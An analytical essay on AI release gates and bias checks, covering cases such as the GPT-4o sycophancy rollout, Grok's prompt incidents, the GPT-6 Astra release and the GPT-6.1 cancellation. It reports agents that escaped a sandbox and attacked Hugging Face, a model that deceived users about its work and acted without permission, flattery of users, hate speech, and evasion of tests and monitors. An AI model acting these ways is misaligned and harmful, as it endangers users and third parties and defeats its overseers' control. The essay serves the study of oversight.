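None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

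A few testers had a bad feeling about an OpenAI update that had good scores. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Some users could therefore have had the flattering version for about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The rollback could not undo anything users had already done on that version's advice, and OpenAI has not said how many of them were harmed.

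OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts. Anyone who read only that account would have taken the episode for a training mistake. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had overridden a warning only because it chose to disclose this a few days later.

OpenAI also changed its approval rules. It had previously used tests of hallucination (making things up) and deception mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a launch. It promised to treat these problems, along with unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to stop a launch. Proxy measurements or testers' impressions could be enough to stop one, even if user trials looked good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even subtle updates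 along with their known limitations. These changes are useful, but OpenAI did not say who would decide whether to stop a launch or how much unease among testers would be enough.

### Would a bias check have changed the decision?

One question in Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony's checklist is whether anyone on the team disagreed. Asking it would have added little here, because the decision-makers already knew about the testers' doubts and had weighed them against the scores.

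It would have been more useful to ask where the favourable numbers came from. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial then used the same kind of ratings as one measure of success. A model that had learned to please people would do well in that trial whether its answers had become better or merely more flattering. An independent reviewer who noticed the overlap could have told the decision-makers that the trial was weak evidence against the testers' complaint.

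A pre-mortem might also have helped. If the staff had imagined the update embarrassing the company and written down why, someone would quite likely have named sycophancy, since they had already been discussing it. The team could then have tested for it.

The testers' remarks look prophetic in hindsight, which makes it easy to judge OpenAI too harshly. Testers may also have felt that some good updates were slightly off. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers express unease about 90% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag nine bad ones and 27 good ones, so a flagged update would have a 25% chance of being bad. These figures are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to replace them.

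Still, a 25% risk would usually justify briefly delaying a routine personality change. OpenAI described its choice as launching or withholding the update, but Cooper's gatekeepers can also choose to hold or recycle. The company could have kept the old model for a few weeks while it worked out what the testers had noticed.

The lack of a sycophancy test explains more of the failure than biased judgement does. A poor score would have turned a vague complaint into a measured fault, and OpenAI might well have acted on it. OpenAI's two accounts show people trusting the measurements they had over a warning about something they hadn't measured, which an outside reviewer can challenge. Neither account shows that anyone distorted the evidence or was unusually optimistic.

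By August, OpenAI had a sycophancy test on which lower scores are better. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if the two scores work the same way, some of the improvement may come from training for the test. An early check on real conversations is more convincing. It found that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. None of these figures covers the withdrawn update, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new test would have caught it.

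By March 2026 OpenAI was also testing for emotional reliance, using simulated users in long conversations, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Tests of single replies would miss a model that gives acceptable individual answers but encourages an unhealthy attachment over many turns.

The April update probably wasn't premature under the definition used for releases, because it appears to have met OpenAI's criteria for launch. The problem was the criteria themselves, so a reviewer who only checked whether the team had followed the procedure would have approved the update.

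### Grok: changes outside the model

Grok answers people on X when they mention it in a post. On 14 May 2025, it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's explanation that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a particular answer on a political topic.

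xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one had got around it. The company promised further checks to stop employees from doing so again, a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and publication of its prompts so that outsiders could examine every change. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review.

In a worse failure in July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and described how to break into an X user's home and assault him. It also repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). In the letter, members of the US Congress asked xAI what tests it ran before updates.

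Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of the incident. On the night of 7 July, an update to code that feeds into the bot restored old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. Grok used them for 16 hours before the company disabled it. Staff then experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible for the behavior. One was not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led Grok to produce more hate speech in threads that were already full of it.

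A gate that applied only to new models would have missed this change. In a letter to lawmakers obtained by Jewish Insider, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, wrote that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. She attributed the fault to the bot's "integration layer", the software connecting the model to X. A thorough review of the model in June could have found nothing wrong, and reviewers would have had no reason to repeat it in July.

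Lim also wrote that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. If so, either the company did not count this code change as an update, or its evaluations did not include replies to extremist threads. A basic trial would probably have caught the fault. Grok was repeating that one trope 100 times an hour, so a trial on even 1% of its traffic would have produced it about once an hour, along with its other replies. xAI could also have run the new code on old threads without posting the replies.

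Another explanation is that Grok was partly doing what xAI had told it to do. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed its published instructions over the holiday weekend before the outburst, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. NPR reports in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that xAI removed that line on 8 July, the same day it disabled the bot. xAI blames only the old instructions. The timing supports its explanation, since the worst posts came within a day of the code change, but outsiders can't separate the effects of two changes made so close together and reversed on the same day.

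A gate would probably have stopped an accidental change more easily than a deliberate one. Reviewers who discovered that old instructions had come back by accident would surely have removed them. If the head of the company wanted a less politically correct chatbot, reviewers would have had to tell him that his own instruction was dangerous. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July. A search for errors wouldn't stop changes like these, because they are policy.

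The openness xAI promised in May did not prevent the July failure either. The software developer Simon Willison found that the line about offending politically correct people was missing from the company's published prompt history, so outsiders could not review it there. xAI staff updated that history by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

Later that month, xAI reported that when users asked a newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web, where it could find a viral joke about "MechaHitler" and repeat the name. Reviewers who read only xAI's code and instructions would have missed this problem, because the bad answer came from the search results. xAI changed the prompt again to fix it (Willison, 2025). That may have been a reasonable repair, but the same sort of change had caused trouble in May, so this one needed its own tests.

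### What counts as a new model?

Developers also have to decide which releases need their own public safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, ten days before the GPT-4o update. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model". TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* notes that GPT-4.1 was not the company's most capable model, although it was faster and more efficient and beat some existing models at programming.

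OpenAI's reason is sensible up to a point, because a model weaker than one that has already passed the tests probably adds little danger, and a full report on every variant would take time that reviewers need for riskier releases. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, replied that the performance improvements made a report more important. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that these reports were voluntary but also the industry's main way of telling the public what it had tested.

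The critics had a stronger case that OpenAI disclosed too little than that GPT-4.1 was dangerous, because nobody showed that the model was unsafe or that OpenAI had failed to test it. But the company asked people to accept its label without showing them the results that would support it. A short statement listing the tests it had run and naming the stronger model it had used for comparison would have taken very little effort.

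The second dispute concerned GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's most capable product. OpenAI released it alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026, with a system card that covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means "state of the art"), Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world at several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and said they could find no public safety tests of it.

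According to a correction added soon afterward, Pro was probably the same model as Thinking with extra software around it, and OpenAI had treated earlier Pro versions the same way. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had explained that Pro was the Thinking model with a setting that does more computing in parallel, so it considered the results for Thinking "strong proxies" and did not repeat most of the safety tests.

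That reasoning works better for some risks than for others. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. A system that makes ten independent attempts and can always recognise a success has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of completing the task. The real gain would be smaller, because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons and the system can choose a failed one. But a single-attempt score could still badly understate what the whole system can do.

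One reader of the post defended the company, arguing that anyone with access to Thinking can ask it the same question many times and pick the best answer. If OpenAI has made sure Thinking is safe even when used this way, Pro adds little risk. This is a good argument if the tests of Thinking included such repeated attempts. OpenAI says it tried various prompts and added software in its capability tests, but it also calls the results a lower bound on what the model can do.

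A separate test of GPT-5.4 Pro would have been more informative for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, than for biology or hacking. OpenAI had put GPT-5.4 Thinking below "High" risk for self-improvement, so a Pro result above that threshold would have called for new safeguards. It already treated Thinking as "High" risk in biology and hacking, so a somewhat better score for Pro might have changed nothing there.

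Mahajan and the co-author replied that the whole system's risks should be measured because the whole system is what people use. OpenAI sold Pro as a separate product, at 12 times the price of the standard version, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. The pair had also seen a large improvement in biology when they accidentally spent $6,000 testing the Pro version of GPT-5.2. But their main table compares GPT-5.4 Pro with rival companies' models, while the dispute is about how much it differs from GPT-5.4 Thinking. They thought a catastrophe from Pro was highly unlikely, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards.

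Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made a simpler request about an earlier Pro model in a comment quoted under the post. He wanted OpenAI to say so if it had skipped a full assessment because the results were unlikely to differ. OpenAI came close to this in April 2026, when its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) stated that the company generally uses the standard model's results as proxies for Pro and tests Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risk. OpenAI had made a similar exception for biology with GPT-5, so the critics may not have caused the change. The company has also begun to report on some updates to existing models, as in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

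### Three failures and their remedies

In these cases, decision-makers discount evidence they have, nobody has built the right test, or a change never reaches the reviewers. These three failures need different remedies, and more than one can occur in the same release.

| Case | Evidence discounted | Right test missing | Change missed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, the testers' doubts | Yes, for sycophancy | No |
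| Grok, May 2025 | No sign of it | Unknown | Yes, someone got around the review |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unknown | Possibly | Probably, for the old instructions |
| GPT-4.1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, since only the public report is known to be missing |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly, if OpenAI relied only on the results for Thinking |

A bias check directly addresses only the problem of decision-makers discounting evidence. It assigns someone other than the sponsor to ask why a warning counted for less than a good score. Of the five publicised cases here, only the GPT-4o update clearly needed this check. But these cases can't show how common the problem is, especially since companies can keep discounted warnings private more easily than a chatbot's posts about Hitler.

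Bias checks can help indirectly with missing tests. A reviewer can ask what harm the current tests would all miss, and send the release back if that harm is plausible and serious. Someone still has to build the new test, because removing bias from the committee doesn't produce the missing results.

Checking reviewers for bias does not help when a change never reaches them. The right control for the May change to Grok was a technical lock that kept any prompt from going live without a second person's approval. For the July change, it was automatic testing of the complete bot whenever its model, instructions or connecting code changed. Both controls would work even if nobody suspected bias.

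These cases also show the danger of letting sponsors classify their own releases. OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update "fairly subtle", called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" and treated Pro as a setting. All three descriptions were defensible, but OpenAI wanted to release the products it was describing.

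## OpenAI in 2026: one model released, the next cancelled

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model it had judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. On 28 September it cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the new model was less honest and more inclined to act without permission. That summer, before either decision, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's computers. The two decisions are easier to compare than the failures of 2025 because OpenAI made them within a month and under the same written procedure.

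### The written procedure

The rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. They apply only to harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The GPT-4o update that flattered users fell far outside them. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that version 2 also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

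Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. The decision then goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company, in a Capabilities Report.
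2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies by outsiders.
3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This sets out how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes stronger ones.
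5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

On paper, this is a stage gate, with set documents and required approval from an identifiable person. The Safety Advisory Group is the closest thing in it to a bias check, but OpenAI's leadership, whose case the group examines, appoints its chair and members. They serve one-year terms and may want to be reappointed. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". In Norway, the Finance Ministry chooses the reviewers so that a project's sponsor can't pick its own.

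The standard of proof is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. A Norwegian reviewer can compare a budget with a P85 estimate, but the advisory group has no number that defines "sufficiently minimize." OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, does at least require the company to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. A reviewer could later compare that record with what happened.

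There is some evidence that the board's committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, reports this testimony but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. The group also found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The committee's members are part-time, and Kolter is the only director of OpenAI's nonprofit who does not also sit on the board of the company it oversees.

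### When a rival goes first

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguard requirements in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

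The clause lets the least careful company set the minimum standard for everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could drop to 50% and still be more protective than the rival. The weaker the rival's safeguards are, the easier it is to argue that the drop adds little risk. There is still a sensible argument for the clause, because if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a strict safeguard inconveniences honest users and prevents little harm.

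OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra. But rivals' models can influence its decisions without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' releases whenever it judges a set of safeguards. This step doesn't require a public announcement, so a sponsor could make the same argument privately. A reviewer should ask how much of the favourable assessment depends on that argument.

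### The Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part, but Astra did not.

Not For Private Gain reconstructs what happened from OpenAI's disclosures. The company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in.

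OpenAI's staff had two chances to stop the hacking tests. On 27 June, they linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

These were go/no-go decisions, even if nobody called them that. A gate before public release could not have covered them because the danger came from testing inside the company. A crash caused by agents that were supposed to be isolated was a good reason to hold the tests until someone could explain it. The warnings were probably less clear in June than they look now, because staff who run thousands of agents must see a lot of odd behaviour that turns out to be harmless. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", so the responders lacked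 evidence that the company already knew how to collect.

In a separate case that summer, OpenAI did withdraw access to a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model, which was built for long tasks, failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had missed. After withdrawing access, the company built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access, a process Cooper would call a recycle.

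### A Critical model and a pause in training

Astra went to the reviewers next. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking capabilities. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

Treating "we can't rule it out" as a reason to apply safeguards helps correct for optimism. Capability tests tend to understate what a model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to use it. A developer that waited for proof would apply the safeguards too late. The rule also makes it harder for a sponsor to get past a threshold by calling the results inconclusive.

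Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and OpenAI used it to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

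OpenAI's new monitoring system alerts the research, safety and security teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, suspicious activity continued because nobody thought that stopping was necessary, but now whoever wants to continue has to show that it is safe. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

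OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical for hacking, the first model to reach that level, and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. In expert tests, Astra had taken over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file. OpenAI planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

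OpenAI also added a gate before its own staff can use a model. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, and "blocking" means that a bad result can keep staff from using the model. Developers have seldom had a gate at this step. The overview does not give the passing score or identify who could override a failure, and the gate's effectiveness depends on both.

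### Was GPT-6 Astra premature?

OpenAI's case for release compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was replacing.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused attempts to trick it into helping with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack nearby systems when given very hard hacking tasks | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |

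These are large improvements. The share of hacking requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, and OpenAI had other layers of protection to catch some of the rest. OpenAI modelled the second test on the Hugging Face attack, so it also addressed a known danger.

But Sol is a low standard for comparison, because it took part in that attack. Astra could be much safer than Sol and still not safe enough, particularly as it was better at hacking. A model that behaves well in a test based on the last incident may also fail in a new way. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes its good behaviour in tests somewhat less reassuring.

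The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but Version 2 did not specify any. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising its protections when it needed them. The group also points out that OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, yet had not updated it in 17 months.

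OpenAI could reply that it specified the safeguards in its August and September posts and stopped the work that fell short of them. That reasonably answers the charge that it ignored the danger, but not the complaint about timing, because only criteria in force before the results came in count under the definition of premature deployment.

The release was probably premature by that definition, because OpenAI had no Critical standard against which to judge Astra. It wasn't necessarily dangerous, since the safeguards may have been entirely adequate and a general duty to minimise severe risk already existed. But outsiders had to trust OpenAI's judgement at the point where a written rule would have been most useful.

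OpenAI acknowledged that its rules needed work. On 18 August it promised to extend the framework across training and release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and OpenAI was preparing a framework to require this.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI published those guidelines on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model wrote better than its predecessors and could complete more difficult tasks without help.

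Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor and overstepped its authority more often. It did not always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It would also carry on with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The two faults are worse together. A user can correct an assistant that exceeds its instructions and reports it, but may never find out if the assistant gives a false account of what it did. A more persistent model also has more opportunities to do something its user never approved.

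Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's (2026) Associated Press article, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, which called the decision a delay. Zeff describes a cancellation, since OpenAI planned to focus on making later, more capable models safer. OpenAI's next flagship release was indeed GPT-6.2.

Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision, but that doesn't establish who made it. The framework gives that power to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Jain's published remarks omit the model's scores, the passing mark and the Safety Advisory Group's advice, which outsiders would need to judge how close the decision was. They also don't cover whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 internally. A system card normally comes out with a model, so cancelling a model can leave the public with less evidence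 about it than releasing it would have.

### What best explains the stop

A bias check could have produced this result, but there is little direct evidence of one. Jain runs safety systems, so at least one senior person responsible for finding problems was involved, but that doesn't show that anyone independent challenged an optimistic case for release. The sponsors may also have accepted the test results straight away, so the cancellation might not have needed such a challenge.

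The comparison with GPT-6 explains more. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had a vague feeling that the GPT-4o update was off, but good scores outweighed it. This time the company had measured the faults. Jain could point to two areas where the new model did worse than the one already on sale, which is much harder for a sponsor to dismiss.

The result of such a comparison depends on the baseline. In an invented example, Sol oversteps its authority in 10% of tasks, GPT-6 in 2% and GPT-6.1 in 4%. GPT-6.1 does so twice as often as GPT-6 but less than half as often as Sol, so a sponsor allowed to choose the baseline would choose Sol. The same model might also have passed if OpenAI had finished it a few months earlier, when Sol would have been the baseline.

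OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6's results on the new versions, according to a note dated 22 September in the GPT-6 system card (OpenAI, 2026). This is good practice because it allows a fair comparison between old and new models. However, the note came only six days before the cancellation, and outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 failed on the old tests, the new ones or both.

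Recent embarrassment probably made OpenAI less willing to overlook the results. GPT-6.1's tendency to act without permission resembled, on a smaller scale, what OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face. According to Beaumont, OpenAI had also disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models again the week before the cancellation. If another incident had followed, OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend releasing a model it knew tended to act without permission.

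Outside pressure was also growing. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The cancellation became public the evening before AI executives were due at the White House. Altman was also due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference that day. He had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and a public example of restraint was useful to the company at that point.

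OpenAI released GPT-6 and cancelled GPT-6.1 within ten weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure, so pressure and embarrassment do not easily explain the different outcomes. The alignment results clearly differed, having improved for GPT-6 and worsened for GPT-6.1. This decline therefore seems the best explanation of why GPT-6.1 failed, while the summer's incidents help to explain why OpenAI took the failure so seriously. The explanation is uncertain because OpenAI paused training again between the two decisions, and the White House meeting was due the day after the cancellation.

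OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by cancelling. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month before and two further models, Sol and Luna, the previous week. Customers already had a new flagship, and OpenAI expected a still better one soon. If GPT-6.1 had been the company's only answer to a stronger rival, the same test results might have led to a different decision. A cancellation with no other recent releases and a lot of revenue at stake would be stronger evidence that the gate works by itself.

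Safety testing still appears to have changed the decision, and most of the evidence from software or public construction does not show even that. The decision is much weaker evidence of reduced harm, because nobody knows what GPT-6.1 would have done in public use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks later. Comparing results for GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the same two measures would show whether the company had repaired the faults in that time or merely skipped a version.

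### The October dismissals

The cancellation relied on researchers who were willing to report bad news. On 9 October, eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The timing alone does not show that the dismissals were connected to GPT-6.1.

The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates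 AI models. Korbak responded that the job was to talk to METR. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an outside evaluator. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for such rules, because leaked details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and developers will not give evaluators much access if they expect leaks. To judge the dismissals fairly, an outsider would need to know what information the three shared and whether the company had accepted similar conduct from other staff.

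The effect on reviewers depends only partly on who is right. Staff who are unsure what they are allowed to say may keep quiet, even if OpenAI would never have punished them for speaking. This makes one of a gatekeeper's most useful questions, whether anyone on the team disagreed, less informative. A "no" is mildly reassuring when people feel safe, but it means very little when they have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator.

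OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations and request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Those rights help with complaints inside the company, but they don't settle what a researcher may tell an outside evaluator. A written list of what reviewers can share, agreed before testing starts, would protect both the researchers and the company's secrets. The board's committee could also examine any proposal to dismiss someone who reviews releases, so that the executives who want a launch don't make the final decision.

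In November, OpenAI gave outside evaluators a more formal role. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the 16th, introduced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The protocols for their work cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and how disputes are resolved, so they address some of the matters that the dismissals had left unclear.

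Assessors from four organisations have less reason than OpenAI's own staff to fear for their jobs, though they still depend on the company for access. Their value as a bias check will depend on whether they see the evidence before the go/no-go decision and can publish any disagreement afterwards. OpenAI announced the assessor programme at about the same time as it released GPT-6.2, so the assessors deserve credit for that model's safety only if they examined it before launch.

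## Anthropic: risk reports examined by critics

OpenAI did not give outside assessors a formal role until November 2026. By then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had spent a year publishing its reasons for thinking its models were safe enough and letting outsiders criticise those reasons. A written argument gives reviewers specific claims to criticise, but whoever writes it usually hopes to reach a particular conclusion.

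### How a risk report makes its case

Engineers call this kind of document a safety case. It argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The author breaks the conclusion into smaller and smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can dispute one claim without rejecting the whole argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, follows this pattern. Its chapter on misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. They include, in paraphrase:

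- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- Severe misalignment that nobody has detected is very unlikely.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- Safeguards would probably limit the damage.
- The authors have considered the right threats.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a hidden dangerous goal (2% likely), the skill to pursue it unnoticed (10%) and a failure of monitoring (20%). If these are independent, the risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.04%. But if all three estimates came from tests, and the model can tell when people are testing it and behaves well only then, all three are too low. If the true figures are 20%, 50% and 50%, the risk is 5%, 125 times as high. A reviewer who checked the claims one by one could miss the weakness they share. Anthropic does list this possibility among the report's limitations.

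### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he blames leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 to produce, according to a passage of the Haddon-Cave Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The work ended in March 2005, 18 months before the fire. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that competent work would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. In a longer extract in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he says the safety case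 became paperwork because of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the Review also described the work as "archaeological". The task was to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe, so people dug those up and did not look for gaps. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the work for the Ministry of Defence. The ministry and its adviser, the technology company QinetiQ, were in a position to object, but the Review found that neither asked intelligent questions.

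Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, thinks the format itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look mainly for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. A colleague, summarising her view in a 2014 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, wrote that regulators can pick up the same habit from the argument they are reading.

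Another engineer on the list, Peter Ladkin, asked why the people who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer from this bias "in spades" if it was such a big problem. This may be partly because they check designs against detailed rules, whereas the author of a safety case chooses both the claims and the evidence. In *Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues (2020) think some of Leveson's objections start from false premises but find the one about confirmation bias credible. The Nimrod safety case can't settle the matter, because the incompetence and cynicism Haddon-Cave described would have ruined any other method too.

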